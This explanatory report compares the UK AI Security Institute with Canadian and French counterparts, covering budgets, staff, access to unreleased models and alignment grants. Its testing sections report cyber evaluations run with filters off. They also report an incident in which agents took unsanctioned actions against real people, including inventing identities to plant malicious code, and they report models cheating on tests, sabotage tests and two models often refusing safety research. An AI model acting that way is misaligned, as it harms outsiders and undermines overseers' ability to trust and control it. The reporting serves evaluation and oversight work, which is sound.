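On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*, it would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development, and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it shares with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

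Kyle called the name change a logical next step and argued that threats to national security had always been the institute's main concern. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the US Vice-President, JD Vance, had warned against excessive regulation. Because of this timing, some critics saw the new name as a gesture towards the US government, which dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

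Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that the government had removed bias from AISI's remit. The remit did shrink in that respect, since ministers had promised in 2023 that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to a possible loss of human control over AI. A regulator can still pursue an employer whose recruitment software discriminates against women, but it lacks AISI's access to models before release, so it usually finds the problem after people have been harmed.

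The change of name to "security" has not crowded out research on whether models do what people intend, though others feared it would. In mid-2026 AISI's research areas still included alignment and control, the study of how to oversee a model that may be partly misaligned. They also included models' ability to copy themselves or evade human control, and the use of AI to influence people's views. In October 2026 its home page featured a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject close to the misinformation work ministers had promised in 2023. AISI also launched its main fund for outside alignment research five months after the change of name.

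Kyle's account is therefore fairly accurate for the most severe risks. Before the speech, AISI had mostly worked on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards and autonomous behaviour, and it continued to do so afterwards. The critics were right about bias, and a team of about a hundred specialists could have covered some of it. The government could reasonably decide that its few people with access to frontier models should study the gravest dangers first, but it did not give the excluded work to any other body with similar access.

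### How much the October increase is worth

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to expand computing, skills and public-sector use of AI. The £2 billion runs from the 2026–27 financial year to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. If AISI's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, slightly below the £66 million AISI quotes.

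The Chancellor, John Healey, then announced an "additional" £120 million, which HM Treasury said would pay for testing new AI systems, research and the development of technical standards. The announcement attached no number of years to the money. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, gave a period of three years for the new AI Economics Institute but none for AISI. The new yearly figure therefore depends on an assumption. Adding the increase in equal parts to the existing £66 million gives:

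- **Over two years:** £66 million + £60 million = £126 million a year
- **Over three years:** £66 million + £40 million = £106 million a year
- **Over four years:** £66 million + £30 million = £96 million a year

The funding most likely covers three years, because three full financial years remained in the government's four-year AI plan when Healey spoke. AISI's yearly budget would then rise by about 60%. The funding could also cover two years, since the government has so far set departments' day-to-day budgets only to 2028–29.

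AISI's budget doesn't cover all the resources it uses. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including the national AI Research Resource, which Bristol's Isambard-AI is part of. A body that had to rent that computing power would need a larger budget to do the same work.

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts Healey's October package for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million, about a sixth of which goes to AISI. The rest includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will detect AI systems that operate outside their intended controls and respond to incidents.

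The unit's job is closely related to AISI's research on control and autonomy. It would be sensible for AISI to study how an agent escapes oversight and for the unit to watch for such escapes in hospitals and banks. The British government would then have a body to act on AISI's findings when a developer does not. But the two will be looking for the same scarce specialists, and the unit could easily fill its first posts with AISI staff.

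### Why researchers join AISI, and why they leave

AISI cannot match what frontier developers pay. In 2024 and 2025 it advertised its most senior technical posts at up to £145,000, slightly over half of which was a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. Frontier developers in London commonly advertise at least twice as much, not including shares. But AISI's top rate is well above what most British professors earn, so the allowance helps it compete for staff with universities more than with OpenAI.

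Access to models makes up some of the difference. A safety researcher at Anthropic can study Anthropic's unreleased models in depth but will rarely see those of a rival. AISI has agreements with several developers, and its staff can compare their models and combine the results with intelligence that no company holds. A job at AISI may be among the most useful available to someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous. It also appeals to researchers who want to work on frontier models without helping to build them.

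AISI's senior staff attracted other recruits. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, a post she later combined with advising the Prime Minister on AI. A researcher on her team then worked for someone with direct access to the head of government, while at a large company the same researcher might be several managers away from anyone who could delay a launch.

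Google DeepMind is not the only nearby source of recruits, since OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London.

Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. AISI still had her advice, but it lost its full-time technical head in the same year that its directors changed. Others have left altogether. David Krueger, a founding research director of the 2023 taskforce, became a professor at Mila in Montréal. Tomek Korbak went from Anthropic to AISI and then to OpenAI.

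These cases show people moving in both directions between AISI and developers, but they don't give a departure rate. When a tester joins a developer, AISI loses experience and the developer gains someone who knows how outsiders look for flaws, which could improve its own testing. The possibility of such a move also gives AISI employees an incentive to be lenient, because they may be judging the work of a future employer. British civil service rules let a department delay the move or attach conditions to it, but they can't remove the incentive, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had softened a confidential report.

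### Canada's two streams

Canada's federal government promised a safety institute in its April 2024 budget and opened it that November with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, roughly a twelfth of AISI's £66 million. The institute does research and is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department.

The National Research Council, the government's own laboratory network, carries out projects that the government chooses, in areas such as cybersecurity. As with AISI, officials can ask a question and expect staff to answer it. CIFAR runs the other stream, in which academics propose projects within the programme's priorities and compete for grants. CIFAR says it administers its programme under ISED's leadership, with the aim of understanding and reducing risks from advanced AI, including malicious use and unintended harm.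 About C$27 million of the first C$50 million was for this stream. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, direct it.

CIPHER, a project from CIFAR's small programme, has produced a tool to help Canadian institutions spot foreign disinformation campaigns. Software sorts through large amounts of material and people judge what it finds. Amii, whose researchers contributed to the project, reports that early-stage investors have since backed CIPHER and that the team is turning it into a larger platform. CIPHER protects Canadians from what other people do with AI and information, but it does not let the Canadian government examine the inside of a frontier model.

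The grants suit research on new methods better than urgent work on unreleased models. A professor with a year's funding can develop a method, train a student and publish without answering to a minister. But if a developer offers access to a new model for two weeks before launch, a grant competition will take too long, and the winner's university may not have secure enough computers. For that kind of work, the Canadian institute depends on the government stream, which is the smaller part of an already small budget.

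In June 2026 the federal government allotted C$50 million to the institute in its "AI for All" strategy. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* described this as an expansion to cover emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models. The money may not all be new, because the institute received the same amount in 2024 and the strategy's total mixed new money with old. If it is all new and lasts five years, the institute would have about C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap, but if it renews the first grant, funding will stay at about C$10 million a year.

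Making evaluations a priority is the more important change because it would bring the institute closer to AISI's main activity, but the institute would still need engineers and access to developers' models. Cohere has promised to cooperate, which could give the institute practice before a larger developer grants it access.

The strategy gave the institute no power over developers. ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists "strong national AI safety capabilities" among the things Canadians need before they will trust AI, along with modern privacy and online safety laws, but is vaguer on enforcement. In *AI Governance at Last*, the lawyers McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues noted that the government intended to expand regulatory oversight, but that critics had faulted the strategy for omitting important details.

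### France's network of existing bodies

The French government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit opened. It decided not to create a new legal structure. INESIA instead links four public organisations that already had some of the necessary skills:

- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency, studies how attackers could use AI or break into it.
- **Inria**, the computer science institute that coordinated France's first AI strategy, supplies research.
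- **LNE**, the national metrology and testing laboratory, develops ways to measure whether an AI product performs as its maker claims.
- **PEReN**, a small group of government data scientists, builds tools for the regulators of online platforms.

Two offices steer the INESIA network. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security works for the Prime Minister and oversees ANSSI, while the economy ministry's directorate for business promotes French industry. Disagreements between them about a company such as Mistral would therefore surface inside INESIA before they reached a minister.

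INESIA's founding tasks were to analyse systemic risks to national security, help put AI regulation into practice, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 keeps these three subjects and adds shared work on methods. A question about a model would go to whichever member knew most about the subject. For example, ANSSI might test whether an AI agent can break into a network, while LNE worked out how many attempts were needed for a reliable result. The steering offices would have to get both to prioritise the work.

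INESIA has no budget line of its own, while AISI has £66 million. INESIA's members pay for the work from their existing budgets and lend their own employees. This keeps INESIA cheap and allowed France to start with experienced people. ANSSI alone employs over 600, though few of them study AI models. But it is hard to tell how much France spends on frontier AI safety, and almost as hard for the French parliament to notice if that spending falls. A budget squeeze at Inria could shrink INESIA even if nobody intended it.

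Because INESIA has no legal personality, it can't employ a researcher or sign a confidentiality agreement in its own name. An American company that wanted French experts to test an unreleased model would have to reach an agreement with one of the members or with a ministry, and then settle who else could see the results. AISI is also backed by a ministry, but the company would deal with a single team whose main job is testing models.

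### Advice without orders

Unlike a medicines regulator, which can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer proves that it is safe, AISI cannot block a model's release. It tests unreleased models with developers' permission, and a company can refuse, shorten the test or withhold information. If AISI finds a serious flaw, it can tell the company, warn ministers and sometimes publish its findings.

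INESIA has no more authority than AISI, but some of its members have more. ANSSI can impose security requirements on operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, and PEReN's tools can support a regulator's investigation. Neither arrangement lets French officials demand access to an American model before its release. Foreign developers' duties in France come from the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces.

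AISI's role as an adviser has become harder to defend as the risks it studies have become more serious. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress on AI agents, but described its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. The argument for keeping it as an adviser is that companies tell an adviser more than they would tell an inspector, because an engineer is more likely to mention a half-understood flaw if doing so doesn't risk a fine. The argument against is that a voluntary system fails when it is most needed, which is when a company has found something alarming, a rival is about to launch and another two weeks of testing would be expensive.

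Keeping testers and enforcers in separate bodies could partly address both concerns. AISI could go on testing while a regulator held the power to require access or delay a release. Developers would still be somewhat less frank with AISI, knowing that its results might reach the regulator. The British government has not set up such a regulator, and until it does, AISI will have technical strength but no authority to require access or delay a release.

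### Safety money against AI money

Britain gives safety a larger share of its AI spending than Canada does. AISI's £240 million is 12% of the £2 billion for the AI action plan. Including the £1.6 billion that the research councils have committed to AI over four years lowers the share to about 7%, although the two programmes may overlap. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts Canada's 2026 strategy at C$2.3 billion, of which the safety institute's C$50 million is about 2%. The government's planned stake in Cohere could cost up to 32 times the institute's funding. Without an INESIA budget, no comparable percentage can be calculated for France.

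These percentages understate government spending on safety because they exclude work funded outside the three bodies. For example, the Canadian institute's budget does not include Bengio's public funding in Montréal, and AISI's does not include a British cybersecurity official's work on AI-assisted attacks. The percentages also depend on what each government counts as AI spending. The total may include a supercomputer for climate scientists, which lowers the safety share without reducing safety funding.

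The gap between the safety bodies and the AI companies is far larger. OpenAI reportedly spent US$6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about £28 million a day. At that rate, AISI's £66 million a year would cover less than two and a half days, a budget of £106 million would cover nearly four days, and the Canadian institute's original C$10 million a year would cover about five hours.

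Most of OpenAI's money went on building models, however, and AISI can test a model without building one. A few skilled people with good access can find a flaw in a system that cost billions. The fairer comparison would be with OpenAI's spending on safety, which the figures do not show. AISI's hundred or so technical staff might compare respectably with a single company's safety team.

The gap matters most where both sides must buy the same things. Long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing, so running a model for a day at a time, thousands of times over, costs much more than asking it a list of questions. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and OpenAI could double the pay of every technical employee at AISI for less than it spent on research and development in a single day.

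## How a government tests models built by foreign companies

AISI has no right to see a model before its release, so it needs the company's consent for each test. By December 2025 its staff had tested more than 30 systems. The British government can use the results to learn what a foreign model can do before the public gets it, but the results make the model safer only if its developer acts on them.

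### One evaluation, step by step

One of AISI's best-documented tests is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for general release, so it offered the model to selected organisations so they could find flaws in important software.

A company's consent usually takes the form of a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what both sides intend but has little or no legal force. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, listed memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Each covers wider cooperation and includes a commitment to work with AISI. Google DeepMind has a research agreement with AISI that covers shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft began collaborating on testing in May 2026.

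The developer then lets AISI's staff send instructions to the model over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's computers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, developers give it access to saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, sometimes before release. The safeguards on these may differ from those on the public version. For hacking tests, developers have let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because the aim is to measure the most a model can do. But AISI often can't train the model further, so it may underestimate what a criminal could do by training a stolen copy.

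AISI's list of risks covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, unsupervised work, escape from human control, weak safeguards and effects on society. For Mythos Preview, it published results on cyberattacks. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI wanted to know whether the model was a real advance and where its dangers lay. AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems because it had run the same kind of tests since 2023.

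AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task given to the model. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI grades these challenges by the experience a person would need, from that of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with at least ten years in the field. The other tasks took place in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely.

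AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range. Its baseline for biology and chemistry is firmer because it gave the same questions it gave the models to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

Mythos Preview had ten attempts at the range, each with up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI later estimated that a run of that length cost about US$85 with two older Claude models, so ten would cost about US$850. Staff time is harder to find than money for these runs. In one experiment, AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a given score. If a developer allows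 a week for testing before launch, testers have to skip most of this work and will probably underestimate what attackers can eventually do with the model.

AISI shares its findings privately with the developer. If the test was of safeguards, the company needs enough detail to reproduce and fix each flaw. A test of abilities may leave nothing to fix, but the company still has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or add protection. AISI also briefs ministers and the security agencies, who may have to prepare for the model whatever the company decides.

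AISI doesn't publish everything it finds. Its December 2025 report gave only trends and named no model or company, so readers could see how fast the technology was advancing but not which developer had a problem. In April 2026, AISI named Mythos Preview, published its scores and compared it with rival models. In both cases, AISI withheld details that could help an attacker.

### How the 2026 results overtook the 2025 baseline

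The December report covered models released up to October 2025 and is already out of date on hacking, the subject AISI has published most about since then.

| Measure | December 2025 report | 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | First model to complete any, in 2025 | Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time (April) |
| Attacks on a simulated network | Low success after the first stage of one range | All 32 steps of another range in 3 of 10 attempts (April) and 6 of 10 (May) |
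| Time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete to double | About 8 months | 4.7 months (February), then faster |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | 4–8 months in general ability, from outside data | 4–7 months in hacking, from AISI's own tests (July) |

The length of task a model can manage grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

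Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. It completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with the equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

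Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the April and May versions were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model improved, because no model had solved that range before.

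The ranges were also easier than most real targets because no staff or software defended them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on various hacking tests. AISI's results partly support that argument, since GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of its cyber ranges. But a second company reaching the same level makes the danger more widespread, and is no reason to think Mythos Preview was weaker than AISI had measured.

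The December report remains AISI's fullest public account of other subjects. In biology, the best models scored up to 60% above the doctoral baseline, answering about 61% of questions correctly. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure when they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that stated an intention to underperform, and found none.

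### Open models and the time left to prepare

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block users or withdraw it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can do these things for every copy. The lag between closed and open models is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before criminals get the same abilities without the safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models to measure how far open models lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On a range called The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from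 November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

AISI trusted the range results less because it has few ranges, but the short tasks have limits too, since only eight of the 70 were at expert level. The comparison also covered only hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made its own assessment with different tests and found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months.

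If the same lag held for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an open model would match them between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because those two models had made unusually large jumps. In August, however, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

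AISI can test an open model without anyone's permission, and no government can take its copy away. But it can download the weights only when everyone else can, which is too late for its findings to delay the release.

### What developers changed afterwards

The best evidence that a British test changed a developer's behaviour comes from biosecurity. Beaumont, then AISI's director, reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse and helped to fix critical ones. He had an interest in promoting the institute, but both companies published accounts that support his.

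OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how the company enforced its rules or to further training of its filters. In August, in the system card for GPT-5, the technical document that accompanied the launch, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found one way past all its layers of protection and that it was releasing the model before it had finished fixing the problem. A company gains little by disclosing an unfixed flaw, so this is strong evidence that AISI found something OpenAI had missed.

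*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, government testers had unusually deep access, including to systems at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, and internal security information. Their findings informed changes to the company's defences. Anthropic wrote that one finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability, but it credited British and American government testers together, so AISI can take only part of the credit. Anthropic's system cards tend to record AISI's testing without linking particular fixes to its findings.

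AISI's wider claim that it helps strengthen safeguards is harder to check. Its experts have found ways around the safeguards of every system they have tested, but the time needed rose from ten minutes to over seven hours between two systems released six months apart. AISI attributed the improvement to new training methods and filters, and to companies' efforts to find and repair flaws faster. OpenAI and Anthropic developed some of those methods. AISI's reports probably helped, but no public record separates their effect from that of the other causes.

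Other results had no visible effect on a developer. Beaumont counted 62,000 vulnerabilities from a project with the security company Gray Swan, but that figure is the number of attacks that worked, not the number of flaws a company repaired. AISI's test of Mythos Preview confirmed that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic had already decided to restrict it when AISI published the results. AISI's early access may have contributed to that decision, though neither organization has said so.

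The British government has acted on AISI's findings more openly. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, has used them to urge better defences. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from AISI when he told a parliamentary committee that the government was changing its approach to AI. According to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI had warned him that AI abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them. Burnham proposed four principles in response, including independent checks on developers. The letter changed the Prime Minister's position, which is a real result for an advisory body, but it has not yet led any developer to change course.

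### When the test became the danger

Testers have to let a model try a task to find out whether it can do it. In July 2026, such a test caused the most serious incident AISI has disclosed. Its staff had asked seven models to find protected data in a cyber range, with access to the open internet and the developers' hacking filters switched off. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of nineteen unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

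Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

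AISI's own mistakes contributed. It had misconfigured some tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the network and stopped all the runs within an hour. These conditions make the 21% a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave in ordinary use. But bad instructions don't explain everything, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

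A week earlier, AISI had published evidence of a milder form of the same tendency. All five models it studied tried to cheat on its hacking tests by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that steals the answer also scores higher than its skill warrants, unless someone reads the record of what it did.

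AISI promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task has a proper solution. It also planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. In late September, AISI published a new simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The incident is also a second case in which a developer made changes. Ticong reported that Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, paused some external hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. AISI's discovery was one of several causes, because Anthropic was reviewing several incidents at once, including some in its own tests. Anthropic later measured severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of the next version, Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It has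 not said how much of that improvement, if any, came from AISI's findings.

The pause also shows how such accidents could limit AISI's testing. Developers lend it models with the safeguards off because they trust it to contain them. If they lost that trust, they might insist on safer conditions, which would make the tests less realistic, or stop lending the models.

### What Canada and France can see

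Neither the Canadian AI Safety Institute nor France's INESIA appears to have published its own pre-release test of an American frontier model, or to have a public agreement that guarantees regular early access to one. Developers may have shown them models in confidence. Canada and France take part in joint tests with other governments, and Britain's AISI agreed partnerships with France's Inria in February 2024 and with Canada that spring. Both countries can learn from British findings through these tests and partnerships, but AISI needs a developer's consent to share confidential results.

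Canada and France have better prospects of testing models from Cohere and Mistral, which already work with their home governments. Because Mistral plans to publish Large 4's weights, a French test before publication could do more good than a British test afterwards.

France may also gain access through the European Union. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Like the other 26 member states, France has a claim to ENISA's findings.

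Britain's advantage comes partly from starting early. AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, nine months before the Canadian institute opened and almost a year before France created INESIA. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had also jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A developer gets more from AISI than from a newer body because AISI can compare the developer's model with dozens of others.

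AISI also has more technical staff and computing power than the Canadian institute or INESIA, so it can start work when a company offers a model at short notice. The other two are not set up to do this. AISI can draw on the British intelligence agencies, which work closely with the American ones. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States, but France does not, so these ties explain Britain's lead over France better than its lead over Canada.

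### How access can fail

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, which had good reason to test it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time and had let AISI test it beforehand, so Anthropic's decision at first looked like one company's choice.

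On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official explained that the developers were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The US government had already temporarily cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models that summer.

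Britain recovered its access within three weeks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and attributed this to close work with the US government. He had reportedly lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quoted him as "very confident" about the latest models but cautious about whether the arrangement would last, since Britain relied on someone else's technology. If his account is right, British diplomacy changed an American decision. The change restored the access Britain had before, but the White House could make the same request again.

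Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects it to. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British AI strategy that depends on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a loss for safety in general, because he thought AISI had more capacity than CAISI. The two arguments are compatible, since American officials can value AISI's skill and still want to see the models first.

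Even with secure access, testers would have too little time. Developers compete to release models quickly, and the tests need more work as the models improve. In about a month, The Last Ones went from unsolved to solved in six of ten attempts, so it will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI plans harder ranges with active defenders, which will take longer to build and run. In a fixed period before launch, testers therefore cover a smaller part of what a new model can do.

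A test before public release may also come too late. Developers use their strongest models internally for months, to write software and help build the next model, and an agent with access to a company's systems could do damage there before any customer sees it. AISI has begun to test for this risk. With Anthropic's cooperation, it placed early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in simulations of safety research inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage the research. Earlier tests on older models had found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. AISI also tests the systems that some companies use to monitor their own agents. But it sees only the models that developers choose to share, and a company could use a model internally for a year without telling anyone outside.

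In November, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. This could reduce the problem, because the experts could see a model while staff were still training it. But AISI would need each company's agreement, or a law, to place them there.

AISI also cannot stop a launch. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but its simulation results did not appear until weeks later, on 28 September. It may have warned OpenAI privately before then, but OpenAI alone decided when to sell the model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require tests of models sold in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all.

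### Why developers agree to it

Developers have kept volunteering models for almost three years, so they must gain something from it. Beaumont says they do so because AISI's tests are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's dozen or more reports support his explanation. The company received expert work on its safeguards at British taxpayers' expense and could fix the flaws before criminals found them.

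AISI's knowledge of rival models and real attackers helps it recruit staff and is also useful to developers. AISI can tell a developer whether that developer's safeguards are unusually weak, without any company having to show its work to a competitor.

An outside test also adds credibility. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, critics could dismiss the claim as marketing. AISI's results mostly supported Anthropic, and they came from a government body with nothing to sell. Anthropic would have had less reason to welcome a finding that its model was ordinary or its safeguards were poor.

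Companies have both commercial and political reasons to give AISI access to their models. The access is part of wider agreements under which companies hope to work with the British government, so refusing it could damage relations with a large customer. Voluntary testing also gives ministers a reason not to legislate, so companies that want to avoid compulsory tests have an incentive to make the voluntary ones look adequate.

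These incentives are strongest when a test requires little from the company and the result is likely to help it. In September, a request from the White House far outweighed them. American developers depend on their own government for export permissions and large contracts, and Britain cannot offer them anything of similar value.

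## How public grants and free software reach alignment research

Testing can reveal what is wrong with a finished model, but alignment research is needed to find a better way to build the next one. Most alignment researchers with full access to frontier models work for the companies that make them. Britain, Canada and France also fund some of this research, mostly through grants to universities and non-profits, and Britain gives away the software its own testers use.

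### Why governments pay for research that companies already do

A frontier developer has good reason to fix a fault its customers notice, such as a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. It has less reason to fund a proof that may take ten years or a design that would make its current training methods obsolete.

Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, two computer scientists who advise Britain's main alignment fund, want more work on provable guarantees, according to statements published by the AI Security Institute. Lincoln argued that a solution must withstand optimisation pressure. Training favours whatever scores well, so a model may learn to exploit an unnoticed loophole in a safety method. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. But nobody knows how to prove much about a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a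 company with a product to launch will rarely try.

Public money also makes publication more likely. A company can keep a safety method secret if publishing it would help a rival or expose a weakness, while academics build careers on what they publish. Public money can fund useful research that no company has an obvious reason to pay for, such as how to compare very rare failures across different companies' models.

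Public grants risk funding work that companies would have done anyway. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and the institute asked applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition to set, but applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme for alignment research is the Alignment Project, an international fund that it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and several charities among the first backers. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors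 could fund start-ups.

Applicants had to address one of two problems set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that don't try. For example, a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a company's backups would address the first problem, and a training method that leaves the agent with no tendency to delete them would address the second.

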